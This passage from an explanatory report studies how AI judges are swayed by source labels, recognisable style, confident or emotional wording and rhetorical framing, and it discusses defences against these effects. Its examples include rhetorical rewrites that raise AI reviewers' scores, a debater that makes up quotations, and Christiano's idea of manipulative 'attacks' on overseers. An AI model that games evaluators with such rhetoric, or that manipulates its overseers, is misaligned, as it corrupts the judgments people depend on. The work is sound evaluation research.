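Popov's AI judges and the human readers in Gallegos and colleagues' study shifted by about the same amount. Popov reported a highly statistically significant result because AI judges give nearly the same score each time and he collected 25,920 ratings for the second study. People vary far more, and each reader saw only one message. But a small shift matters more in an AI judge than in a human reader, because the judge may repeat the same error across millions of verdicts and a system in training can learn to exploit it.

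The labels also differed. In both labelled conditions, Gallegos and colleagues told readers that the author was an expert, and Boissin and colleagues compared a human expert with an AI tool that gave detailed evidence. Neither study's labels gave readers much reason to discount the message. The larger shifts in AI judges came from labels that separated a known author from an unknown one, or that seemed to conflict with the opinion expressed. People also respond strongly to such contrasts, as Huber and colleagues' reviewers did when the finance paper carried a Nobel laureate's name instead of a little-known author's. The results from Gallegos and Boissin therefore don't show that human evaluators resist source labels in general.

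The evaluator's task may matter as much. Marioriyad and colleagues' judges saw two labels side by side and had to choose, so even a slight preference could decide a close call. Readers in the persuasion studies saw one message with one label. They reported their own views on a policy or belief, not the quality of a piece of work, and people can think less of a source while still taking its advice. The messages were also full of facts, which Gallegos and colleagues suggest makes them convincing whoever wrote them. AI judges showed a similar pattern, with an average shift of 23 points on stories and 18 on factual explanations across all the cues Marioriyad and colleagues tried. Labels seem to have more effect when the text gives the evaluator less information to judge by.

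The cleanest test is to show people and AI judges the same texts and labels, but the few such comparisons disagree. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a study in which both groups trusted identical content more when it was labeled as human-written. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues biased people's judgments of fallacies more than those of language models.

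## How writing style and content reveal a hidden source

An evaluator can sometimes identify a source even after its name is deleted from the prompt. The wording can reveal it, since an official who has read Model K's advice before may recognise "without a shred of doubt" as one of its stock phrases. Labels left elsewhere in the pipeline (the chain of steps that brings an output to the evaluator) can also reveal it, for example if the name survives in the title of an attached file. So can content that only one side would argue. If only the water utility wants the Mill Lane well reopened, advice to reopen it probably came from the utility's AI, whatever its wording.

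### Recognising a model by its wording

Stylometry identifies authors from measurable writing habits, such as recurring phrases or sentence length. Dietrich (2026) applied it in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* to the system for grading political statements described in the previous section. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 statements five times, under the same instructions and with model names removed. Two other models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, supplied texts for an "unknown" class. Dietrich trained T5-base, a very small language model, to sort the analyses into the five classes.

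The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's texts that the classifier finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier gets a high F1 score for a source only if it finds most of that source's texts and is usually right when it names that source. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6, given no training examples, found only 44% of the Mistral texts, but it was right about 91% of the time when it labeled a text as Mistral's. Its F1 for Mistral was 0.59. The overall score is the average F1 across all sources, and a perfect score is 1.

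T5 scored 0.991 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, and 0.978 on 24 new statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the correct one of the four commercial families 70.4% of the time without examples and 99.6% of the time with 40 labelled examples. Without examples, Llama-3.3-70B did no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

A model's five analyses of one statement closely resemble each other. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a classifier can score well by matching near-copies, without learning anything about style. Dietrich therefore also ran a test using only statements absent from the training data. With about 220 training texts, this lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.87, so near-copies had raised the original score. With 440 texts or more, the difference almost disappeared, so the classifier was evidently relying on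 style.

One phrase that gave GPT-5.2 away was "not verifiable as stated", which it used in nearly every analysis.

Dietrich's study has a single author and covers only 55 statements and one kind of task. Its "unknown" class is also easier to identify than it sounds, because the training and test texts came from the same two models. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a classifier named the right one of five model families 99.7% of the time on familiar subjects and versions. Its accuracy fell to 84% on newer versions of the same families and to 74% when the subject changed as well. A classifier like Dietrich's would probably need retraining whenever a developer updated a model.

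The newest general-purpose models need no such training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No model got above 35% on texts from the other eight labs, and texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 were usually mistaken for Claude's.

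Language models can identify people too. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public, and at least one author of 46% of research papers posted after its training data ended. It did much better with people who had published a lot online. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) used a language model to link anonymous peer reviews by the same person among tens of thousands of candidates, and the model succeeded far more often than chance. Removing authors' names may therefore hide little from an AI referee, at least when the authors are well known.

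In all these tests, researchers asked the model who wrote the text. A judge asked only which answer is better may never consider who wrote each one, so these figures show what a judge could infer but not what influences its verdicts.

### Labels left elsewhere in the pipeline

Dietrich's earlier study of model names in the same political system shows that masking a prompt can easily miss a label. The advocates saw the names of the fact-checker and their peers, and a supervisor received the advocates' own names along with their scores. The supervisor was a fixed formula, so the names could not affect it, but an AI in that role would have seen them.

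Masking names only in the revision round seemed to show no bias, which Dietrich attributed to the effects of two sets of names cancelling out. Compared with hiding both sets, showing names increased the advocates' movement towards their peers by 0.03 points for the all-Claude team, 0.04 for the all-Gemini team and 0.09 for the all-GPT team, but reduced it by 0.03 for the mixed team.

A simpler explanation fits the numbers at least as well. In the partial test, the fact-checker's name was visible in both the masked runs and the comparison runs, so the test could not have detected the name's effect. The names in the revision round had almost no effect on their own, so there was little to cancel.

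There may also have been no effect. None of the differences reached two standard errors. Dietrich ran the fully labelled version twice with the same set-up, and the two runs differed by 0.06 points for the Gemini team and 0.04 for the mixed team, which is more than the effects reported for those teams.

The practical advice holds despite these doubts, because a test that masks one route doesn't show whether the source is revealed through others. Masking a source requires searching everything the evaluator receives, including notes from other systems, filenames and the output itself. Dietrich notes that answers from Gemini models sometimes include a statement that Google trained them.

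### Content that gives the author away

A model's choices can identify it even when it writes nothing. When Chae and colleagues had ten models pick story ingredients from the same list of ready-made sentences, a simple program that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

Desai and colleagues ran a similar test on prose, using stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as an AI's in 98% of the stories, compared with 72% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. Rewording alone may stop hiding the source as judges improve.

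In a dispute, an argument's conclusion can reveal its source. Anyone who knows that the utility wants to reopen the well can guess who is behind an unsigned argument for reopening it. This resembles the implicit consultancy effect that Recchia and colleagues describe. Editing can't remove this clue without removing the conclusion. A developer comparing two AI systems can assign the sides at random, so that an argument's position no longer indicates which system wrote it. That doesn't work when a system has its own reasons for favouring one answer.

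### What judges do with a familiar style

A recognisable source matters little unless it affects judges' ratings. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that AI judges' preference for their own summaries was linked to their ability to recognise those summaries. Later work has found that AI judges prefer AI text in general, with much weaker evidence that they prefer their own.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by an AI, and asked which item to choose. A small group of research assistants also chose between descriptions. Neither the models nor the assistants were told who wrote each one. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's version.

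| Item | GPT-4's text, people | GPT-4's text, AI judges | GPT-3.5's text, people | GPT-3.5's text, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Research papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. It is also uncertain whether the people were right, since the question of which description is better has no correct answer.

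Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the same data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* to test whether each model especially favoured its own text. Models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from their general tastes, with a 95% range from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the answer bears on the company's business, but the calculation uses public counts that anyone can check.

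If AI judges share this taste, switching to a judge from another developer won't protect a human author who competes with an AI. The shared taste matters less when both candidates are AI systems, though the judges in this experiment also agreed that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions than GPT-3.5.

Judges can prefer their own answers because those answers are right. Żatuchin's survey cites a study in which this explained most of strong judges' self-preference on checkable tasks. In another study, which compared answers of equal quality, eight of 20 judges favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's.

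In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had each judge compare its own answer with another model's on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged that it had beaten its rivals 73% of the time, when the true figure was 66%. In the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, judges were much more likely to pick their own answer if they could identify it as theirs (a correlation of 0.63).

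### Whether rewriting hides the source

If judges recognise their own answers by style, changing the style should help. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise the answer and less likely to choose it when it was wrong. For four additional judges, accuracy on these cases rose by 3 to 7 points, for example from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited answers. Across all questions where only one answer was right, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

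A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased the rival's answer into its own style, it became better at recognising its own answer and more likely to choose it wrongly. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once it could no longer use style as a clue. It had already given the wrong answer itself, so it found that answer convincing. A rewrite that keeps an answer's content still lets the judge use its agreement with the answer as a clue.

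That was a hard test of rewriting, because the judge did the rewriting itself and changed only the rival's text. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had a third model rewrite both answers in the same lively style. They measured self-preference as the gap between how often a judge picked its own answer and how often a panel of other models picked it. Rewriting cut this gap by more than half, from 3.3 to 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B and from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

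In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how well their software could identify which of eight models had written a text after the text was rewritten. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Version of the text | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original | 81% |
| Fully paraphrased by an AI | 72% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped of openings, endings, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 56% |

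Although the last version is hardly readable, the software still identified the source of more than half of the texts. The type of task mattered more. On unedited responses to prompts it had not trained on, the software identified the source of 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 36% of rewrites of a given text and 39% of syntheses of given sources. Rewriting and synthesis leave a model few choices about content and structure. Free-form argument, the kind of text debate and consultancy produce, may be the hardest to anonymise. Accuracy was also lower on short texts, at only 22% to 27% for 50 words of the most heavily altered text.

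Rewriting seems to hide people better. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that personal narratives became much more alike when AI models revised them, and that matching by style alone failed to link over 85% of the revised texts to their originals. But those texts averaged only 244 words, and the matching used simple measures such as word length and letter patterns. Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting only partly hid human authors from frontier models.

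Rewriting a text with an AI model leaves detectable marks. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) describes a detector trained on pairs of original mathematics problems and AI rewrites of them. Given one of each, it picked out the rewrite about 88% of the time, and almost as often when the rewriting prompt asked for a different style. It also worked on rewrites by other models, so it had learned general features of AI rewriting. Marks of AI writing can survive human editing too. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their own style, and the results were still closer to AI text than to what they wrote unaided.

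A rewriter leaves traces of its own style, which are harmless if every output has them. If only one side's text is rewritten, the traces identify that side, and the judge may favor it if the judge has the preference that Laurito and colleagues found. The safest arrangement is probably to send every output through the same rewriter, one that is neither the judge nor a competitor. Dietrich recommends paraphrasing the advocates' texts before another model reads them but did not test this.

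Developers can test whether rewriting works on their own outputs by asking a strong model to name the source of each rewritten text. If the model does no better than chance, the rewriting hides the source from that model. If it does better, developers can compare evaluators' verdicts on the texts it identified and those it did not, allowing for differences in quality, to see whether the remaining clues favour any source.

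## Removing confident and emotional wording

Even when neutral rewriting fails to hide an output's author, it can still remove the pressure that the wording puts on the reader.

### The procedure

The rewriter looks for five kinds of wording. The advice on the Mill Lane well contained all of them.

| Kind of wording | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "Without a shred of doubt, the Mill Lane well is safe" | The Mill Lane well is safe |
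| Emphasis | "Every further day of delay" | While the well is closed |
| Praise | "a spectacular turnaround from eleven positive samples" | In March, eleven samples were positive |
| Emotion | "cruelty to the 400 families hauling bottled water up their stairs" | 400 families are using bottled water |
| Ornament | "the nightmare is over" | Deleted |

Wording about certainty is the hardest to handle. The rewriter can delete "without a shred of doubt" because it gives the official nothing to check. But if Model K had written that the well was "probably safe", deleting "probably" would turn a cautious claim into a firm one. The rewriter therefore has to keep any doubt that the author attaches to a particular claim, along with the numbers, names, conditions, comparisons and recommendations.

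A developer could run the procedure in four steps:

1. Remove the source labels.
2. List the items that must survive, such as figures, dates, test conditions and the conclusion.
3. Send every output through the same independent rewriter with the same instructions.
4. Compare each rewrite with the list, return failures for repair, and discard any that still fail.

For long outputs, the rewriter will usually be a language model because editing by hand is slow. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the second and fourth steps for scientific papers. A program checked that citations, cross-references, equations, code and similar items were intact after each rewrite, sent violations back to the rewriter, and discarded papers that could not be repaired.

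Such a program will not detect a sentence whose meaning has shifted. When Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, had AI models reduce persuasive passages to short factual statements, one model turned the demand "Introduce the law!" into the prediction "The law will be introduced." They also asked models to make persuasive passages more subtle while keeping the content. AI detectors scored about 20% lower at telling these passages from neutral ones than on the human originals. A rewriter that only softens the wording could therefore leave the evaluator with a text that still influences them without looking persuasive.

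### Six kinds of rhetoric in 4,200 manuscripts

Li and colleagues tested which rhetorical choices change the scores that AI reviewers give. They anonymized 120 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human rating. Two AI systems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then each rewrote every paper along six dimensions of rhetoric, once in a "positive" and once in a "negative" direction, producing 2,880 manuscripts. Another 1,200 manuscripts combined all six positive rewrites or repeated them, bringing the total to 4,200 including the originals.

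Five AI reviewers (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) scored every manuscript on a ten-point scale. They were not told that the manuscripts had been rewritten. The table shows the average change from each reviewer's score for the original.

| Dimension | Positive version | Change | Negative version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stresses the reported comparisons and patterns | +0.29 | Reports them with less stress on any advantage | −0.30 |
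| Novelty | Claims and novelty stated assertively | +0.19 | Stated cautiously | −0.35 |
| Scope | Findings framed as broadly as the evidence allows | +0.14 | Tied to the settings tested | −0.29 |
| Contributions | Announced and signposted | +0.19 | Blended into the narrative | +0.05 |
| Technical register | Formal and explicit | +0.14 | Plain | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | Sophisticated and dense | +0.02 | Simple | +0.01 |

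Some combinations of rewriter, reviewer and prompt showed larger effects than these averages. Positive evidence framing raised scores by up to 0.93 points, and cautious novelty claims lowered them by up to 0.73. These effects could matter for acceptance. Li and colleagues treat a score of 6 or more as a weak acceptance, and the share of such scores was 13 percentage points higher for the positive evidence version than for the negative one. The difference was 12 percentage points for novelty and 9 for scope.

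Some rewrites lowered scores. Claude Sonnet 5 scored rewritten papers about 0.2 points below the originals on average. Under the standard prompt, papers that an AI reviewer had first scored between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points from positive evidence framing, while papers first scored 8 or more lost 0.19. Part of this difference is a statistical artefact, because a very high or low first score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and a paper at the top of the scale cannot score higher.

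Applying all six positive rewrites at once was no more dependable than applying them one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8's combined versions gained 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under a stricter one. GPT-5.5's combined versions gained 0.02 and 0.05, less than its single positive rewrites gained on average. A second round of rewriting helped Opus further, and a third added little. Showing the rewriter a review of its first attempt worked slightly worse than asking it to rewrite again.

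The strict prompt told reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. It cut the average score of the rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93 but did not make reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. Framing evidence positively raised scores by 0.38 points under the strict prompt, compared with 0.20 under the standard prompt. Changes in the overall score also tracked changes in the ratings for soundness and contribution much more closely than changes in the rating for presentation. The reviewers apparently counted the rhetoric as scientific merit, so telling them to ignore presentation would not prevent the effect.

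Most of these figures come from one review of each manuscript by each reviewer, though averaging three reviews by GPT-5 mini gave nearly the same effects. No human reviewers read the rewritten papers, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have reacted differently.

### How much of it was rhetoric

Li and colleagues describe the six dimensions as presentation, with the scientific content held constant, but the results give some reason to doubt this for three of them. The gap between the positive and negative versions was 0.59 points for evidence, 0.54 for novelty and 0.43 for scope, the dimensions closest to what a paper asserts. It was 0.01 for vocabulary and syntax, the dimension closest to pure style.

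The positive evidence prompt asked the rewriters to be clearer about which method, baseline, metric and dataset each comparison involved, so a reviewer who gave that version a higher score may simply have understood the experiment better. Scope is also part of the content. A paper that claims its method works on a whole class of tasks is worth more than one that claims it works on a single benchmark, if both claims are supported. Similarly, "the well is safe to reopen" and "the well is safe to reopen in dry weather" are different advice.

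Every version of a paper reported the same experiments and numbers, so a competent reviewer should be able to work out what those support however the paper describes them. If the cautious description was accurate, taking off a third of a point for it punishes honesty, but if the original understated its results, the assertive version was the better paper. Li and colleagues told the rewriters to stay within what the evidence supported, but their automatic checks covered the papers' structure, not the accuracy of the claims. Experts would have to mark each claim as overstated, accurate or understated to show which kind the AI reviewers rewarded.

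I would have a neutral rewriter remove only some of the wording in these three dimensions. It can cut intensifiers and boasts about novelty, but it should keep the comparisons a paper makes, and the settings it says they cover, in the author's terms. A rewriter that applies "be cautious" to everything will do roughly what the negative prompts did, and if only one output goes through it, that output will probably score lower than the others.

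### Expressions of certainty and doubt

AI judges seem to penalize hedging more than they reward confidence. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) took answers to factual questions and added either a confident phrase, such as "I am confident that", or a doubtful one, such as "I'm not sure, but", leaving the rest unchanged. They gave five AI judges the question, the correct answer and the edited answer, and asked whether the edited answer was right.

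GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, 91.2% with a phrase of confidence and 73.7% with a phrase of doubt. Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, accepted 95.0% of the plain answers and 47.8% of the hedged ones. GPT-4-turbo, by contrast, accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. In a second test, the judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, and hedging only the right one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 77.3% to 58.0%. Most judges preferred plain answers to confident ones, and confident ones to hedged ones.

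The penalty for expressing doubt can reverse a comparison between two systems. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, that figure fell to 22.8%. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it to stop admitting doubt.

Nine human annotators did not show the bias. They were right about 87.3% of plain answers, 87.3% of confident ones and 87.0% of hedged ones. However, each version had only 100 answers, and the annotators had little reason to rely on tone because they could see the correct answer.

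The judges in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges, some of them newer, on pairs of answers that people had already ranked. An AI model made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less so. After this change, 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's initially correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 9.0% for Kimi K2, 10.3% for o4-mini, 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 68.4% for Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge.

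Some of those reversals are chance, because a judge may give a different verdict when it reads the same pair twice, and the measure does not subtract this. Across all the biases tested, the edits turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts right. The test may also have missed some of the bias, because Zhou and colleagues kept an edited pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human ranking. This would drop the pairs whose new wording had misled a strong judge.

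People are easier to persuade when they don't have the correct answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which were right on only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions. Participants generally overestimated the systems' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

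Steyvers and colleagues then varied how sure the explanations sounded. Language models assign a probability to each possible answer, which often tracks how likely the answer is to be right. When the wording matched that probability, with less certain language for less likely answers, people's confidence became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Deleting every expression of certainty would have removed this benefit. But it depends on honest wording, and training a system to win approval can reward it for sounding sure. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,161 people became more confident after seeing an AI's answers, and even more so when they also saw how confident the AI was.

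When the evaluator is an AI judge, a rewriter who keeps "probably" preserves the author's meaning but may lower the output's score. Removing the word hides a real doubt. Reporting confidence separately, using the same format for every output, may avoid both problems.

### Emotional tone

Emotional language might be expected to win judges over. Recent AI judges mostly appear to mark it down.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven ordinary AI judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. Each compared two correct answers to the same question, one clearer and more coherent than the other. A language model had rewritten one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep its content, conclusion and length.

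A typical typed decision model picked the better answer 99% of the time before the rewriting, but 42% of the time when the better answer had an emotional tone. The ordinary judges released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were also biased by tone. They were no less sensitive to it than judges from 2024, although their sensitivity to the order of the answers had almost disappeared. Most irrelevant cues mainly reversed verdicts that a typed decision model had been unsure of, but emotional tone also reversed confident ones.

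The judges may have been partly right to change their verdicts. One of the angry rewrites began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and ended "end of story!" The better answers in this test were better only because they were clearer and more coherent, and an outburst can damage both qualities. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only rewrites with equal clarity could isolate the effect of tone. They also found that some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, as one would expect if some had harmed the answer more than others.

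Zhou and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since adding emotion made only 3.0% to 8.3% of correct verdicts wrong for the same four general-purpose judges. But they added the emotion to the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes emotional writing would reject that answer even more firmly and look unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues make this point about benchmarks in general and recommend putting each cue on both answers in turn.

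If AI judges do punish emotion, neutral rewriting will mostly help authors who use emotional wording, rather than protect the judge. It would still prevent errors when a sound answer is badly phrased. These experiments added a tone or a phrase to plain text and measured how much the verdicts worsened. None of them rewrote ordinary outputs in plain language and measured whether the verdicts improved, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what neutral rewriting could gain.

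### Adjusting for style instead of removing it

A developer can also leave the text unchanged and correct the verdicts afterwards. LMArena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote, takes this approach. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one before the site reveals the names. Style still affects the results even though the names are hidden. Longer answers and answers with more headings, lists and bold text tend to win more votes.

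LMArena's ranking gives each model a strength, and the difference between two models' strengths predicts how often one beats the other. Style control adds a second term:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength difference + style weight × style difference)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The software finds the strengths and the style weight that together best fit all the votes, then ranks the models by strength alone.

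In a hypothetical example, model A writes 900 words, model B writes 300, and B is the stronger model by 0.2. The style difference is the difference in length divided by the total length, or 600/1,200 = 0.5, and the style weight is 0.8. A then wins with probability sigmoid(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = sigmoid(0.2), or 55%, so a ranking based on votes alone would put A first. With answers of equal length, A would win only 45% of the time, so style control puts B first.

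The method needs answers that vary in style. If A always wrote three times as much as B, votes comparing the two could not show whether A won because its answers were better or because they were longer. The software has to learn the weight of length from the many other pairs in which the lengths differ.

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on LMArena. The score belonged to an experimental chat version that the public could not download. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and tightened its rules. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd.

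Style control had moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. It adjusted for length and formatting, so a friendly tone still counted towards a model's measured strength, although the two versions may have differed in more than style. LMArena then published an analysis that also adjusted for sentiment and emoji, and soon afterwards made style control the default for its main text ranking. Developers can still compete on any feature that a fixed list of adjustments omits.

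Style control can also remove too much. Some long answers win because they cover more of the question, and the formula cannot separate this from a preference for length. It would then lower a model's score for being thorough, just as a careless neutral rewriter might delete a useful comparison along with the boasting around it.

Retraining the judge is another option. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had the misleading style, and report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Like style control, retraining works only for the features that someone thought to include.

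The best approach for a developer depends largely on how many verdicts there are. A style weight is an average over thousands of votes, but in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment the effect of an emotional tone depended heavily on the particular text. An average can correct a ranking of models, but it is little help in determining whether style decided any one verdict. The official judging the Mill Lane well has one piece of advice and no pool of votes, so the only one of these corrections she could apply herself is to rewrite the advice.

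## Reducing outputs to short standardised claims

Reducing the advice on the Mill Lane well to short standardised claims lets the official check it one claim at a time, whereas a neutral rewrite is still a paragraph that she has to judge as a whole.

### Extracting and checking the claims

A developer can build such a list in four steps:

1. A language model, the extractor, splits the output into statements that each make one assertion and make sense alone.
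2. The extractor enters each statement on a form, next to the evidence the author cited and the confidence the author expressed.
3. A person, a program or a second model compares the statement with the evidence and labels it.
4. The evaluator receives the labelled forms without the original text.

Researchers have used the first and third steps to measure the accuracy of long AI answers since at least 2023. According to *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), the FActScore method split answers into atomic facts and compared each with a knowledge source, and SAFE later checked such facts by searching. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), keeps extraction and checking separate because an isolated error is easy to miss among correct sentences. The pipeline in *MaxIM* (2026) uses different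 models for extraction and checking.

The checking prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) offers three labels (supported, contradicted, not enough information) and has the checker quote the passage behind its choice. Suppose Model K had cited evidence for its advice. Part of the official's list might then look like this:

| Statement | Evidence cited | Confidence expressed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crack in the casing is sealed | Repair log | Stated as fact | Supported |
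| All three samples taken since the repair were free of *E. coli* | Laboratory reports | Stated as fact | Supported |
| The contamination entered through the crack | Engineer's note calling the crack the "likely" entry point | Stated as fact | Not enough information |
| The well is safe to reopen | The statements above | "Without a shred of doubt" | Left to the official |

The third row shows why the form needs a confidence column. The engineer wrote "likely", but Model K's output presented the claim as fact, and a neutral rewrite would have repeated it without flagging the difference.

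Extraction prompts differ in how they handle doubt and wording. *EvoTrustRAG* instructs its extractor to omit hedges, which would lose the author's doubt unless the form recorded it elsewhere. HallDetect's extractor copies claims word for word, so that the checker tests what the author asserted and not a "silently corrected" paraphrase. The prompt in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) instead asks the extractor to rephrase claims neutrally in its own words. Because copying keeps the rhetoric and rephrasing might change the claim, a developer can show the evaluator the neutral statement and also give the checker the original sentence.

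Splitting a sentence can also strip a condition from part of it. If Model K had written "With the pump off, the samples were clean and the water was clear", a poor extractor would produce two unconditional claims, "The samples were clean" and "The water was clear". The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) lets the extractor attach a qualifier, such as context or cause, when the fact would be unclear without it.

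### Verified quotations in debate

Some debate experiments use a related format for evidence. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debates about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge has not read the story, but the debaters have, and they can include certified quotations from it. The judge knows that the quoted words are in the story, even if the debaters make up other things.

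Certifying quotations is an easy way to stop debaters from making them up. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge in an experiment, the critic routinely made up quotations and the judge was easily swayed. A program that searched the transcript for the quoted words would have caught the fabrications. Certification does not establish that the words support the debater's point, or that the next sentence doesn't reverse them.

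### Limiting how much the overseer reads

An older argument for short messages is that they help protect the overseer from manipulation. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made it while developing iterated amplification, a proposal for supervising AI on tasks too hard for one person to judge. In this proposal, an overseer answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants. Developers then train a new model to give the group's answers directly, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round.

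In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a message that would make even a well-meaning overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because ten copies of the same person would all fall for the same argument. He proposes splitting every question until each piece is simpler than the simplest attack.

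He measures simplicity by imagining a process that draws questions at random from those a person might ask. The complexity of a question *Q* is

complexity(*Q*) = −log P(the process draws *Q*)

A piece of a question is usually simpler than the whole question, because many other questions could have produced the same piece. "When did this happen?" might come up while asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, or while asking whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. By one rough calculation, if a question splits into 16 pieces, each piece has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original, so a reader who sees the piece should still face about 32 equally likely originals.

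Christiano then asks how many messages a team could test for attacks. One person writing a message every 30 seconds could write about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people could write 2 million. He suspects that a deliberate search would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so testing the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random messages looks feasible. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on a set of 10⁸ messages to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰. These two thresholds are intuitions about a careful, well-briefed person, and nobody has measured them.

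William Saunders worked out what those numbers mean for the length of a message in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, written in 2018.

| Kind of message | Length at about 10⁸ possibilities | Length at about 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

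The second row follows from 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸. Ordinary English can run longer because each word limits what is likely to come next. Saunders's figures imply about 6.3 realistic choices per word, so ten words allow 6.3¹⁰ ≈ 10⁸ possibilities.

Saunders calls a reader with this restriction a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and may read as much of the input as that time allows.

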